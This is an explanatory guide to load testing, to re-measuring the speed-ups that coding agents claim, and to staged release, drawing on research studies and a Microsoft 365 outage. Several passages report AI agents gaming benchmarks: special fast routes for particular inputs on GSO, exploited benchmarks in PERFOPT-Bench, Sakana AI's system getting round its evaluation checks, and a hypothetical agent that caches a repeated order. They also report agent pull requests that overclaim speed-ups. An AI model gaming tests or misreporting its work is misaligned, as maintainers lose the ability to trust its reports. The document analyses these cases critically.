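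The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, that nobody gives up waiting, and that the queue can grow without limit. It also assumes that the work per request follows an exponential distribution, with many short requests and a few long ones. If every request needed the same amount of work, the added millisecond would raise the mean response time from 55 to 556 ms instead of from 100 to 1,100 ms. If the work varied more than the formula assumes, the waits would be longer. Real servers also have several processors. The figures are therefore only a rough guide, but waiting times rise steeply near full capacity in all these cases.

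A server at 99 per cent load takes many minutes to reach these averages, because its queue must first grow to its long-run length. A one-minute test would therefore make the slower version look much better than it is. The average also doesn't show how long the slowest requests take. If the server handles requests in the order they arrive, the model predicts that one in 100 will take more than 4.6 times the mean, which is over five seconds for the slower version.

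### Failures that appear under load

Requests may also wait for something other than the processor. Different causes of delay produce different load test results, so a developer can use the test to check an LLM's diagnosis as well as its proposed fix.

**Lock contention.** A lock lets only one request at a time use a piece of shared data. If each request holds the lock for 5 ms, the system can complete at most 200 requests a second. Throughput should therefore level off while the processors are partly idle, and doubling the number of waiting clients should double the response time. Adding processors to such a system, as an LLM might recommend, won't raise the throughput.

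*AI Query Compilation for Unified and Optimized Execution* (2026) reports this pattern for queries that share a single accelerator chip. The chip runs the queries one at a time, as if they shared a lock. As more clients ran queries at once, total throughput stayed at 1,377 rows a second and average latency rose in proportion to the number of clients.

**Exhausted connection pools** Applications usually keep a fixed pool of open database connections that requests share. Suppose the pool has ten connections, and the order page holds one for the whole 140 ms it takes to respond. By Little's law, the application can serve at most 10/0.14, or about 71, pages a second. Beyond that rate, requests will probably have to wait for a connection even if the database is mostly idle.

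An LLM might recommend a configuration change that doubles the pool to 20 connections. If the pool is the bottleneck, the limit should rise to about 143 pages a second. If the database is already working as fast as it can, each page will hold its connection for 280 ms, and throughput will stay at 71 pages a second. The batched query also reduces demand on the pool, because each page takes only 46 ms and ten connections can then serve 217 pages a second.

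LLMs may well suggest automatic retries when someone asks for more reliable code, but retries can cause a retry storm. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 60. The database pauses for a few seconds, requests time out, and the application sends each one again. The server now receives 120 requests a second, so the queue keeps growing and requests keep timing out even after the database has recovered.

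Brooker (2023), in *Open and Closed, Omission and Collapse*, simulated a milder version with a server that was busy 80 per cent of the time. The server answered most requests in about 0.1 ms, but one in 1,000 took about 10 ms. When clients sent a second request after waiting 15 ms, the queue grew without bound. That timeout had seemed safe because it was more than 15 times the 99th percentile of the server's own processing time.

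A test at a constant rate may never trigger the problem. The tester should pause the database for a few seconds under normal load, then watch whether response times return to normal. If retries are keeping response times high, the server will receive more requests than the load generator's simulated users originally made.

**Memory growth.** Suppose new code keeps 20 kilobytes from each request in memory and never frees them. At 90 requests a second, memory use grows by about 6.5 gigabytes an hour. A ten-minute load test would add only about one gigabyte and might pass, but a server with 16 gigabytes free would run out in about two and a half hours. With a leak like this, memory use should rise with the total number of requests and stay high after the load stops. A cache filling for the first time looks similar until it levels off, so the endurance test has to continue past that point.

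### Load generators that wait for replies

Even with a realistic mix of requests, a load test can give wrong results because of when it sends them. *Open Versus Closed* (Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter, 2006) distinguishes two models. In an open model, new requests arrive whether or not the server has answered earlier ones. In a closed model, a fixed number of users each send a request, wait for the reply, perhaps pause to think, and then send the next.

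*LLMRunner* (2026), which describes a tool for testing LLM servers, gives the request rate in a closed test:

request rate = number of users / (mean response time + mean think time)

In a closed test, the request rate falls when the server slows down. Real visitors keep coming when the server is slow, because they can't see how long the queue is before they arrive.

This can hide a large slowdown on the order page. Suppose ten simulated users each send a new request as soon as they receive a reply. If each request takes 10 ms of work, the server completes 100 requests a second, and by Little's law the mean response time is 100 ms. If the work grows to 11 ms, the server completes 91 requests a second and the mean response time rises to 110 ms. The developer would see a slowdown of 10 per cent, but if 90 visitors arrive every second regardless of how quickly the server replies, the same change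 makes the mean response time eleven times as long.

Schroeder and colleagues found similarly large differences on real systems. They sent an Apache web server requests from a day's traffic to the 1998 football World Cup site. At the same load, mean response times differed by orders of magnitude between the two models. In a closed test with 50 users, at most 50 requests can be waiting, whereas an open queue has no such limit. Adding users narrowed the gap slowly. When requests varied greatly in size, response times in a closed test with 1,000 users were still much lower than in an open one. Slow or unreliable networks reduced the relative difference, because network delays are the same in both models.

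Neither model describes a website exactly, since people arrive independently but then make several requests, waiting for each reply before sending the next. Schroeder and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a site behaves like an open system if visitors make up to about five requests each and like a closed one if they make ten or more. A public sign-up form is therefore close to an open system, while a stock-control program that the same 40 clerks use all day is close to a closed one. An open test of the stock-control program would exaggerate its delays.

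A generator that waits for replies also leaves out many of the slowest requests. Gil Tene popularised the term "coordinated omission" for this error. Suppose a tester plans to send 100 requests a second for a minute, and the server answers each in 1 ms but freezes once for three seconds. A single client that waits for each reply records one slow request and about 5,700 fast ones, so the 99th percentile is 1 ms. If the generator had kept to its schedule, about 300 more requests would have arrived during the freeze, and the 99th percentile would be about two and a half seconds.

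In Brooker's simulation without retries, 99th-percentile latency was below 1 ms for a single client that waited for each reply before sending the next request, and over 25 ms for an open workload. He calls the example a little extreme, but says he would write the faulty loop, which sends a request, waits and records the time, if he weren't thinking about it, because it is the simplest.

Testers can avoid the error by sending requests on a fixed or random schedule. If the generator falls behind, they should measure each response time from when the request was due. In its open mode, *LLMRunner* sends requests at random times at a chosen average rate, but it limits how many can be unanswered at once. When a test reaches that limit, the generator has to wait, and the results become too optimistic again.

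According to Brooker, almost all stable production systems also cap either the number of simultaneous requests or the rate of new ones. A test should therefore include the real system's limits and count rejected requests, which are failures from the user's point of view.

### AI-generated systems under load

Few published studies have load-tested AI-generated servers, queries or configurations. Studies of AI-written code more often time one task at a time. In *Demonstrating GenDB* (2026), for example, LLM agents wrote custom code that ran five representative database queries in a total of 249 ms. This result measures speed, which Peng and colleagues list separately from how a system behaves as demand grows.

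Zhang and colleagues' microservice benchmark, in which a coding agent left a contended lock in place, is an exception. Two further studies from 2026 used load tests, one on a database that LLMs had written and the other on an LLM that adjusted a running system's settings.

In *SpecDB*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents write a complete relational database in 23,779 lines of code. The researchers tested it with TPC-C, a standard benchmark that simulates clerks entering a wholesaler's orders and payments. The database ran for 60 minutes without errors. With ten simulated warehouses, it processed 130 new orders a minute, compared with 128 for PostgreSQL and 127 for MySQL, and its response times were similar to PostgreSQL's.

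Those three throughput figures are weak evidence of which database is fastest, because TPC-C is a closed workload in which simulated clerks pause between transactions. Under the standard rules, the pauses limit each warehouse to about 13 new orders a minute, or about 129 for ten warehouses, however fast the database is. The test therefore shows that the generated database kept up with about two new orders a second for an hour. To compare capacities, the researchers would have to add warehouses until each database fell behind. The agents had also tuned the code on 20-minute runs of the same benchmark, so it might do worse on a different workload.

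Lou and colleagues write that an LLM can produce a database component that compiles and passes its unit tests within minutes, but that the first realistic workload exposes failures. Fixing one failure moves the bottleneck elsewhere, and the patches introduce new faults. Typical mistakes include searching every page of storage for free space and never deleting old versions of records, neither of which would be noticeable for a while on a small database. To address this, they had the agents copy designs from nine established databases and then repeatedly repair the result against a load test.

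*Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (Chauhan and Pendyala, 2026) studied configuration changes to HAProxy, a load balancer, which is a program that distributes requests among several servers. Every ten seconds, an LLM read the servers' error rates and could reduce or stop traffic to a server. The researchers ran 240 ten-minute tests, 16 of them without an LLM, on groups of three to nine servers with ten simulated users per server. About a third of the servers were faulty and returned errors for 5 per cent of requests.

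Most of the 15 open-weight models that used at least about three billion parameters at a time reduced errors by roughly 88 per cent. With three servers, that would cut the share of failed requests from 1.7 to about 0.2 per cent. But tail latency became 2.6 to 2.8 times as high, because the remaining servers had to handle all the requests. The queue formula explains why this can happen. If three servers each run at 60 per cent load and the LLM removes one, the load on the other two rises to 90 per cent, and the mean response time for a request that takes 10 ms to process rises from 25 to 100 ms.

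The LLM had no data on the delays users experienced, and its instructions mentioned only errors. An operator who measured only errors would have considered the change a clear success. Tail latency is the obvious guardrail metric here.

Smaller models were unreliable, and in the worst run users received nearly eight times as many errors as without any LLM. Larger models were often unstable. Across all the models, the LLM removed exactly the faulty servers at some point in 149 runs, but in 83 of those it had reversed the decision by the end of the run. A server that receives no traffic returns no errors, so it can appear to have recovered. A test that stopped after the first correct decision would have missed these reversals.

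Chauhan and Pendyala ran each combination of settings once, using the same random seed and simulated servers whose faults never changed. The largest model had 35 billion parameters, and more capable models might be steadier. The simulated users waited for each reply before sending another request. With open traffic, tail latency could have increased more.

### Load tests written by LLMs

LLMs can also write the load test. Grafana Labs' *Generate test scripts from natural language with Grafana Assistant* (2026) announces a feature that turns a plain description into a script for k6, the load generator that Chauhan and Pendyala used. The company argues that most engineers know which scenario they want to test and that the hard part is turning it into a working test. OctoPerf compared an AI system's test plans with a professional tester's and found the AI plans workable but often lacking in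 context. It considers people essential for modelling realistic user journeys. Both companies sell load-testing products, and OctoPerf's comparison was informal.

Choosing the workload may be harder than writing the script, because nobody can run every combination of users and requests. In *Microservices Performance Testing with Causality-enhanced Large Language Models* (FORGE 2025), Mascia, Guerriero and colleagues asked two LLMs to pick workloads that would make a system exceed a performance limit. A workload consisted of the number of users, the kind of requests they made and how quickly new users arrived. The limit was three standard deviations above the average of past runs.

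Each LLM received records of past tests. In some versions it also received causal paths, which are chains of influence that an algorithm had estimated from the records, such as a path from the number of users to the response time of one service. The table shows how often the workloads that Gemini 1.5 Flash picked actually caused slow responses. The last column is for the version with only the strongest paths.

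| System | Past tests only | Past tests and causal paths |
|---|---|---|
| µBench, an artificial application | 68% | 72% |
| TeaStore, a simulated web shop | 100% | 100% |
| Sock Shop, a simulated web shop | 31% | 50% |

Gemini found all the workloads that caused slow responses in every case, so its mistakes would only have wasted some testing time. Missed workloads are more serious, because nobody runs them and the problem stays hidden. When it had only past tests, Phi-3.5, a much smaller model, found 42 per cent of the workloads that overloaded TeaStore's processors. With causal paths, it found 11 to 13 per cent. Both models are old. The records also covered the whole range of workloads in the study, so the study provides little evidence about conditions that a system has never experienced.

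As with unit tests, an LLM that tests its own code may repeat its mistakes. If it treats two or three items as the usual order size, the code may work only for small orders and the test may include no large ones. Writing the test in a fresh conversation helps here too, provided the LLM receives a description of the real traffic. Someone else should set the pass threshold. In *ChaosEater* (2025), a system in which LLMs test whether software survives deliberate failures, the LLM that adds the pass or fail rule to a k6 script receives the threshold in its instructions.

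Someone who can't read the load test's script can still ask whether it waits for replies, requests different orders each time, and checks that the pages contain the right information. They can also check the test by having a developer add a 1 ms delay to every request on a copy of the current version. If the test at peak demand still reports no difference, it would also miss a recommendation that added the same delay.

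## Re-measuring the speed-ups that coding agents claim

Coding agents rarely report how their changes behave under heavy traffic. When Peng and colleagues compared performance-related code changes by agents and human developers, at most 5 per cent of the changes that came with any evidence included a figure for how well the code scales. The usual claim is that a piece of code now runs faster, which a developer can check by timing both versions.

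An agent normally submits its change as a pull request, a proposal that shows the lines of code it would add and delete and explains why. The project's maintainers then merge it into the project or reject it. The explanation may cite a profile, which records how much of the running time each part of a program uses and so shows where a fix could help. It may also cite a benchmark, a program that times a fixed piece of work, to show whether the fix made the code faster.

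### Why one timing proves little

The same code takes a slightly different time on each run, partly because other programs compete for the processor and memory. Suppose a fix makes a page 2 per cent faster, and individual timings have a standard deviation of 5 per cent. If the developer times each version once, the old code will look faster in about 39 per cent of comparisons. With 12 timings of each version, the old code will still have the faster average 16 per cent of the time. With 100 timings, this happens about once in 400 comparisons. Large gains are easier to detect. If the fix makes the page 10 per cent faster, the old code will look faster only 8 per cent of the time, even with one timing of each version.

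Repeating a test doesn't remove an error that affects the same version every time. If the developer always runs the old code first, the new code may look faster because its data is already in memory. Programs that compile themselves while running also need time to warm up, as in a load test. Details unrelated to the change can affect the result too. Qi and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Mytkowicz and colleagues, who turned a claimed speed-up into a slowdown by altering the order in which a tool joined the parts of the program, or the size of the settings that the operating system passed to it.

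The order of the runs can cancel some of these errors. Suppose a computer heats up and each run takes 1 ms longer than the one before. If the developer runs old, old, new, new, the average delay is 2.5 ms for the new code and only 0.5 ms for the old code. If the order is old, new, new, old, both average 1.5 ms. Using the same machine for both versions matters too. In research on rented cloud computers, Laaber and colleagues could detect a 10 per cent slowdown only when they ran both versions on the same machine in random order.

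### Claims from rejected pull requests

Qi and colleagues re-measured some of the speed-ups that agents had claimed in public projects. They started with 71,677 pull requests that six coding agents had opened by October 2025. They narrowed these to 1,262 that fixed a performance problem, using a text filter, then LLMs, then their own review.

Maintainers had merged 57 per cent of the fixes they had decided on. They gave no reason for 61 per cent of the rejections and asked for a measurement in only 3 per cent. Fixes that came with a measurement were no more likely to be merged than those without one. A project's past treatment of agents predicted its decision much better than the evidence in the pull request did. Projects that had merged at most 40 per cent of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33 per cent of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90 per cent accepted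 84 per cent.

For the first re-run, the researchers randomly drew 30 rejected fixes whose pull requests reported a measurement. Seven would not run, for example because they needed a live database. For each of the other 23, an LLM agent that didn't know the maintainers' decision timed the code with and without the fix, three times each. Where possible, the agent used the workload named in the pull request or a benchmark that came with the fix, but in 16 cases it had to create its own workload.

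The researchers counted a numerical claim as reproduced if

measured speed-up − 1 ≥ ½ × (claimed speed-up − 1)

where the speed-up is the old cost divided by the new one. A claim of "three times faster" therefore needed a measured speed-up of at least two. A claim without a number needed at least 1.2.

| Result of the re-run | Rejected fixes |
|---|---|
| Claim reproduced | 6 |
| Faster, but by less than the rule required | 4 |
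| No measurable change | 5 |
| Slower | 6 |
| New code crashed | 1 |
| New code did not contain the claimed change | 1 |

The median speed-up was 1.02, or almost nothing, and some changes made code much slower. One altered how a database query applied its row limit, which made the query 80 times slower on 1,000 rows. A new cache in an add-on for the 3D graphics program Blender made a benchmark 57 times slower. The pull request for that cache included before-and-after profiles, but both came from the same version of the code, so comparing them couldn't have revealed the slowdown.

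Some of the rejected fixes were valuable. One cut a chart's redraws by a factor of 37, and another removed a loop that made 20,000 unnecessary calls in ten seconds when a page loaded. But two of the ten fixes that made the code faster also broke something. One made a tool that finds the buttons and links on a web page 1.19 times as fast, but the new version found only 1,334 of the 2,000 on a test page.

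### Claims from merged pull requests

The second re-run covered 30 merged fixes and used a stricter procedure. Qi and colleagues timed each fix on three sizes of workload. At each size they ran each version 12 times, in the order old, new, new, old. They counted a fix as successful if it cut the median time at the largest size by at least 5 per cent and the difference was statistically significant. If the pull request had claimed a number, the confidence interval also had to reach that number.

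By this standard, 18 fixes succeeded and three improved the code by less than claimed. The other nine failed, six because they gained less than 5 per cent and three because they made the code slower. Only ten of the 30 pull requests claimed a number, and four of those claims held.

Whether a fix helped often depended on the size of the workload. Eight fixes were slower than the old code at one of the three sizes, and five of the 18 that delivered a speed-up did so only at the larger sizes. In one Java library, an agent had replaced a linear search, which checks keys one by one, with a binary search, which halves the remaining possibilities at each step. The new search was 4.8 times faster with 600 keys but 9 per cent slower with the four keys in the pull request's own test.

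It also failed to find keys in some collections, an error that the project later corrected. To look for such problems, the researchers generated tests that ran the changed lines and compared the outputs of the two versions. The outputs differed for 24 of the 30 fixes. In ten cases the difference was intended or harmless, but the other 14 fixes changed the program's behaviour in ways the pull request hadn't mentioned. Ten of these 14 failed or gave a different result on inputs that the code was supposed to handle. For example, one fix to a permission check could refuse access that a user should have inherited from another role.

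The agents' own tests would have caught few of these problems. For 28 of the fixes, the tests that came with the new code also ran on the old code. For 17 of those, every test passed on the old code too, so the tests couldn't show whether the fix achieved anything. One test in the wider collection allowed 100 ms for a task that the old code finished in about 41 microseconds, so the code could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

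Eighteen of the 30 merged fixes succeeded, compared with six of the 23 rejected ones. This difference doesn't support the conclusion that maintainers recognise good fixes, because the researchers chose the two samples differently and judged them by different rules. They included only rejected fixes that had a reported measurement, and only merged fixes that changed a test and that they could build and run without a network, a database or a graphics processor.

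These choices also make the failure rates uncertain. The workloads the LLM agent built may have missed situations in which a rejected fix helps. The merged sample favoured small, self-contained fixes, whose gains disappear most easily, so nine failures in 30 may be more than usual. The samples are also small. Even in a random sample, six successes in 23 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 13 to 46 per cent.

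In an earlier study that Qi and colleagues mention, Yi and colleagues tested LLM-written changes for 65 Java tasks on benchmarks written by human developers, and about a third of the plausible changes brought no measurable gain. Both studies suggest that a plausible fix often does little, but neither gives the failure rate for coding agents in general. Qi and colleagues didn't re-run fixes by human developers, so their study can't show that agents' claims are less reliable than people's.

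### The evidence that agents and people report

The comparison by Peng and colleagues includes human developers. It covers what was reported in pull requests between December 2024 and June 2026, but the researchers didn't run any of the code. From the third row on, the table covers only pull requests with reported evidence.

| | Agents | Human developers |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 54.4% | 73.3% |
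| Reported some evidence that the change worked | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Mainly a benchmark | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Mainly reasoning about the code | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Included a performance figure | 50.9% | 52.4% |

Multiplying the rates shows that only about 42 per cent of the pull requests in either group gave a figure that a maintainer could try to reproduce. That estimate is rough because the extraction software missed figures that appeared only in images or linked pages, and about one in eight of the pull requests it flagged contained no real performance result.

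The pilot for this study, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), found that 45.7 per cent of agents' pull requests reported some evidence, compared with 63.6 per cent of people's. In the larger study, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Timing may explain part of this change, since the pilot's data ended in August 2025. In the first half of the larger study's period, agents reported evidence slightly less often than people (69.5 against 74.1 per cent), and in the second half slightly more often (88.0 against 83.5 per cent).

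The pilot's samples were also small and unequal. It had usable data on 280 pull requests from agents and only 77 from people, and the human ones came from more popular projects. The pilot's result is outdated, so it isn't good evidence that agents don't check their work.

The gap in benchmark use closed because agents started to report more benchmarks, while the human rate stayed about the same. Among agents' pull requests that included evidence, the share that relied mainly on a benchmark rose from 31.6 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 60.1 per cent a year later. But Peng and colleagues warn that agents may have learned to imitate how people report benchmarks without measuring any better. One pull request in the pilot claimed a 7,400-fold speed-up but contained no benchmark code, so a maintainer had nothing to re-run.

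Reports from both groups often leave out the downsides. A cache usually makes code faster by using more memory. Peng and colleagues found 96 pull requests that added a cache or buffer and reported a gain in speed or data traffic, but only 17 also reported higher memory use. Memory use is therefore a sensible guardrail metric when re-measuring a caching fix.

### How benchmarks for agents score a speed-up

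Researchers also use "benchmark" to mean a set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Three such benchmarks, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, are built from past performance fixes in real projects. Each gives an agent the code from before a fix and compares the agent's solution with the human one.

In *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the agent receives the code and a performance test. Its solution succeeds if it gives correct results and reaches at least 95 per cent of the speed of the human fix. A task has several performance tests, so the benchmark has to combine their results, and the choice of average matters. Suppose a change makes one test ten times slower (a speed-up of 0.1) and another 1,000 times faster. The geometric mean of the two speed-ups is √(0.1 × 1,000), or 10, which makes a harmful change look excellent. GSO uses the harmonic mean instead:

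overall speed-up = number of tests / sum of (new time / old time)

Here that is 2/(10 + 0.001), or about 0.2. If each test took one second before the change, the two together would go from two seconds to about ten, so 0.2 describes the result much better.

SWE-Perf times a project's existing unit tests and counts only the reduction in running time that a statistical test supports. SWE-fficiency times scripts written to exercise the slow code and gives an agent partial credit for achieving some of the expert's speed-up.

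Agents did badly on these tasks in 2025. When Shetty and colleagues introduced GSO, the best model solved fewer than 5 per cent of its tasks on the first attempt, and two models reached only about 15 per cent with ten attempts. A correct diagnosis didn't help much. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 5.7 per cent of the tasks when given a plan that described the human fix. Qi and colleagues reported that agents achieved less than 23 per cent of the experts' speed-up on SWE-fficiency.

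Those results are now out of date. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, looked at ten sets of publicly submitted solutions to GSO and SWE-fficiency. On 384 of the 450 tasks with a reliable human fix, at least one of the ten solutions matched or beat that fix. This count takes the best of ten solutions to each task, so any single agent may have had a much lower rate. A maintainer who receives one pull request doesn't know whether it is the best of the ten.

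The human fixes were less dependable than the scoring assumes. Chen and colleagues re-ran each fix three times on each of four types of cloud computer, which had the same number of processors and amount of memory but different processor models. They checked whether each fix was faster than the original code in all 12 runs, and whether it still met the rule that had qualified it for the benchmark.

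| Benchmark | Tasks | Human fix faster in every run | Human fix met the original rule in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

Most of the GSO fixes still helped, but often by less than the benchmark requires. In SWE-Perf, the typical human fix changed the running time by only 0.03 per cent, while the result for a typical task varied by 1.4 percentage points between runs, so the effect was too small to distinguish from noise. This may be because the unit tests spend little time in the code that the fix improved. A developer who times a project's ordinary tests before and after an agent's change could miss a real gain for the same reason.

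Rankings of agents also depend on how a benchmark combines results across tasks. GSO and SWE-fficiency had eight submissions in common, and they ranked nine of the 28 possible pairs in opposite order. SWE-fficiency's scoring rule weights poor results so heavily that a submission's ten worst tasks, out of 498, accounted for 58.5 to 82.8 per cent of the weight in its score. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that the agent's next fix will work on a particular project.

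### Agents that measure their own fixes

An agent can benchmark a fix before submitting it and try something else if the fix doesn't help. Qi and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Garg and colleagues had an agent do this on 81 performance bugs in software for Microsoft's .NET platform. Its success rate rose from 3 to 20 per cent, or from about two bugs to 16, though it still failed on four bugs out of five.

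*PerfAgent* (2026) describes an agent that uses a profiler to refine its changes step by step. It outperformed two other agents on GSO and on a smaller version of SWE-fficiency, but it scored much lower on GSO than on SWE-fficiency. SWE-fficiency tests a change with the script the agent was given, while GSO also uses hidden tests with different workloads. Some of the speed-ups an agent measures therefore seem to be specific to the workload it measured.

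An agent that keeps changing code until a number improves may improve the number without improving the software. Suppose a developer gives an agent a benchmark that requests the same 50-item order 200 times. The agent stores the finished page after the first request and returns the copy for the other 199, so the median response time falls from 140 ms to 1 ms. Real customers mostly open different orders, so they gain almost nothing, and those who return to an order may see old stock levels. Here, the developer could spot the problem because 1 ms is far below the 40 ms the page needs even without stock lookups.

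Shetty and colleagues found similar shortcuts on GSO, where agents added special fast routes for particular inputs or adjusted compiler settings instead of fixing the slow code. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and Xie (2026) tested seven combinations of LLM and agent software on 12 long optimisation tasks. Some of the large speed-ups came from exploiting the benchmark, and they conclude that raw speed-up is unsafe as a score. Their benchmark adds hidden correctness tests, verifies the speed-up and audits the agent's steps.

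In the best-known case, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system in 2025 for writing faster graphics processor code in Nvidia's CUDA language. Outside users found that some of the large speed-ups it reported were not real, and the company acknowledged that the system had found a way around the checks in its evaluation code. The system had measured the speed of its code many times, but always with the same flawed test, so more runs would have given the same false result.

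Agents still have reason to keep measuring, since the .NET result suggests that they produce better fixes when they do. But once an agent has used a benchmark to choose its fix, a good score on that benchmark is weaker evidence that the fix works, because the agent may have selected an attempt that happened to run fast or one that exploited a flaw in the benchmark.

### What an independent re-run adds

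An independent re-run uses a workload the agent didn't optimise for and timing code it couldn't change. For the order page, the developer could take several hundred real orders of different sizes, keep them from the agent, and time both versions on them, alternating between the two. A cache that helps only with repeated requests would lose its advantage, unless customers request the same orders repeatedly. Comparing the pages the two versions produce would also reveal missing items or wrong stock levels.

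Whoever re-runs the fix also has to time the right thing. Qi and colleagues describe a pull request in which GitHub Copilot postponed some slow start-up work until the program received its first command. Copilot reported that loading time had fallen from about 170 ms to 13 ms. Re-timing the loading step might well have confirmed this, but the maintainer rejected the fix, pointing out that every session sends that command, so the work would still happen a moment later. Timing a whole session would have shown whether users waited any less.

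Similarly, a benchmark of one function can show a large gain that hardly affects the whole page, as Amdahl's law implies. In another case from the same study, a reviewer asked for evidence that the code was "a hot path", meaning code that runs often enough for its speed to matter. Copilot had already said that the gains were much smaller than it first described, and the fix was closed within hours.

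A re-run can also confirm that a claimed speed-up is real. *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?* reports that LLMs' proposals for real software ranged from severe slowdowns to new strategies, and that in a few cases an LLM found an improvement that an experienced developer had missed. A maintainer who distrusts all agents would reject these improvements along with the bad proposals. Six of the 23 rejected claims held up when someone later checked them.

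Re-measuring a speed-up often takes little time and effort. The simpler procedure that Qi and colleagues used took at most thirty minutes per fix on an ordinary computer, and an LLM agent did the work. Someone who can't read the code can ask a second agent to do the same in a fresh conversation. That agent receives both versions and a description of real use, times each version repeatedly, and reports any difference in their output. The check is less independent than it looks if the second agent also invents the workload, so it is better if the person supplies real examples where possible.

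The gain a maintainer should require depends on the fix. One that deletes unnecessary code may be worth merging even without a measurable benefit. One that adds a cache should show a clear gain, because someone has to maintain the cache and it can serve out-of-date information. If the re-run shows a gain of 1 per cent, with an interval from −2 to 4 per cent, the maintainer has no good reason to add the cache.

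## Staged release and failures in production

A fix that passes re-measurement and a load test has been tested only on requests that somebody chose. Operators usually introduce a change to real traffic in steps, so they can find remaining faults while few people depend on the new code.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Copied traffic, with the replies discarded | Crashes, delays and wrong answers on real requests | Customers' reactions, and anything operators switch off for the copy, such as payments |
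| A small share of servers or users | Faults that affect ordinary requests fairly often | Rare faults, and problems that grow with the number of users |
| Larger shares | Rarer faults, and strain on shared databases | Conditions that don't arise during the rollout |
| Everyone | Whatever happens from then on | How the old version would have done under the same conditions |

### Copied traffic

The new version can run beside the old one and receive a copy of each request. Customers get the old version's reply, while the operators' software compares the two replies and discards the new one. Suppose the batched query for the order page leaves out discontinued items. The first time a customer opens an order containing one, the old version lists 12 items and the new version lists 11. The comparison exposes the fault even if nobody thought to test discontinued items.

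Some replies differ harmlessly, for example because they contain the current time. Operators can filter out these differences by sending the same requests to two copies of the old version and ignoring the kinds of difference that also appear between those copies.

Copying traffic to the new version works best for requests that only read data. A copied purchase could charge the customer twice, so operators have to disconnect the new version from the card provider, and the test then doesn't cover payment. If both versions read from one database, the copies also add to its load. Copied traffic can't test the new sign-up form at all, because visitors still fill in the old form with its eight fields.

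### A small share of real requests

Next, servers running the new version answer a few real customers. Engineers call these servers the canary and compare them with a control group of servers that run the old version at the same time. It helps to restart the control servers as well, so that both groups begin with empty caches.

If a fault affects each request with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

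chance of seeing it at least once in *n* requests = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table applies this to a fault that affects one request in 10,000.

| Canary requests | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 4.6 | 99% |

A test needs roughly 3/*p* requests to have a 95 per cent chance of revealing a failure that occurs with probability *p* on each request. By the same rule, after 10,000 requests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as three in 10,000.

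On a site that gets 90 requests a second, a canary with 5 per cent of the traffic takes almost two hours to receive 30,000 requests. If the operators watch it for only ten minutes, they have a 24 per cent chance of seeing the fault.

They may also fail to notice it when it occurs. Suppose ten in every 10,000 requests already fail for other reasons. Among 30,000 requests, the old version would produce about 30 failures and the new one about 33, but chance typically moves such counts by five or six. The A/B test formula shows that detecting the difference reliably would take about 1.6 million requests in each group, or four days at this rate. Sorting the failures by type is much quicker, because a single error message that the old version has never produced is enough reason to investigate.

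The calculation also assumes that every request has the same chance of failing. If the 30,000 requests come from 300 customers, the canary may never receive the unusual input that triggers the fault. A fault that appears only on the last day of the month will not appear on the 12th, however many requests the canary receives.

### Widening and rolling back

If the canary looks healthy, operators widen the release, perhaps to 25 per cent, then half, then everyone. Some problems grow with each step. Suppose an LLM recommends a change that doubles the number of database queries, and the database was busy 60 per cent of the time before the release. The last column uses the simple queue formula for load tests.

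| Share of traffic on the new version | Database load | Mean query time, compared with an idle database |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 2.5 times |
| 5% | 63% | 2.7 times |
| 25% | 75% | 4 times |
| 50% | 90% | 10 times |
| 100% | 120% | Grows without limit |

Comparing the canary with the control group would not reveal the danger, because both share the database. The operators would see it if they also tracked the database's total load. A rise of three points at 5 per cent of traffic implies a rise of 60 points at full release.

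Many systems roll back automatically, returning traffic to the old version when the canary's failure rate or tail latency exceeds the control group's by a set margin. This suits people who can't judge a change by reading it, since they can withdraw it without knowing why it failed. But they have to choose the right measurements in advance. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update reached users over two days, and no automatic rule could have stopped it without a metric for sycophancy.

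Rolling back a release also can't recall emails that have already been sent. The old version may be unable to read records the new one has written, so developers need to keep the two compatible until the release is complete. A change also gets harder to reverse over time, as later changes come to depend on it.

### The Microsoft 365 outage

On 12 November 2026, Outlook and other Microsoft 365 services failed around the world because of a change that had passed load tests, a staged release and more than three months of ordinary use. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reproduces a summary of the causes by Microsoft's executive vice-president for Copilot, agents and platform, Charles Lamanna.

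The change was a fix for gateways, the servers that receive users' connections and pass them on to services such as email. Because of a defect in the fix, lock contention inside an internal process made requests pile up under some loads until the server stopped responding. Microsoft began releasing the fix in July, expanded it worldwide over several weeks, and saw no problems.

Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they used a different mix of traffic and mostly ran on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The contention was worse on newer machines with more cores, so software that coped on a weak machine could still fail on a strong one.

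Microsoft runs two separate gateway systems so that many services can switch to the other if one fails. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* describes one such move, based on the company's final report. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, after a routing problem in the eastern United States, the Teams chat and meeting service automatically moved to the gateway that also served Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was offline. If the remaining servers shared its traffic equally, each would have carried about 16 per cent more than usual before the Teams traffic arrived.

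Nothing failed for another 15 hours. Then North American traffic reached its daily peak, and the main incident began at 16:20 UTC. As servers stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management sent their connections to healthy servers, which made those more likely to fail too. Once North American capacity ran out, traffic moved to other regions, and servers there began to fail as well. A separate fault kept the barriers between groups of servers from containing the damage. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the North American servers were unresponsive.

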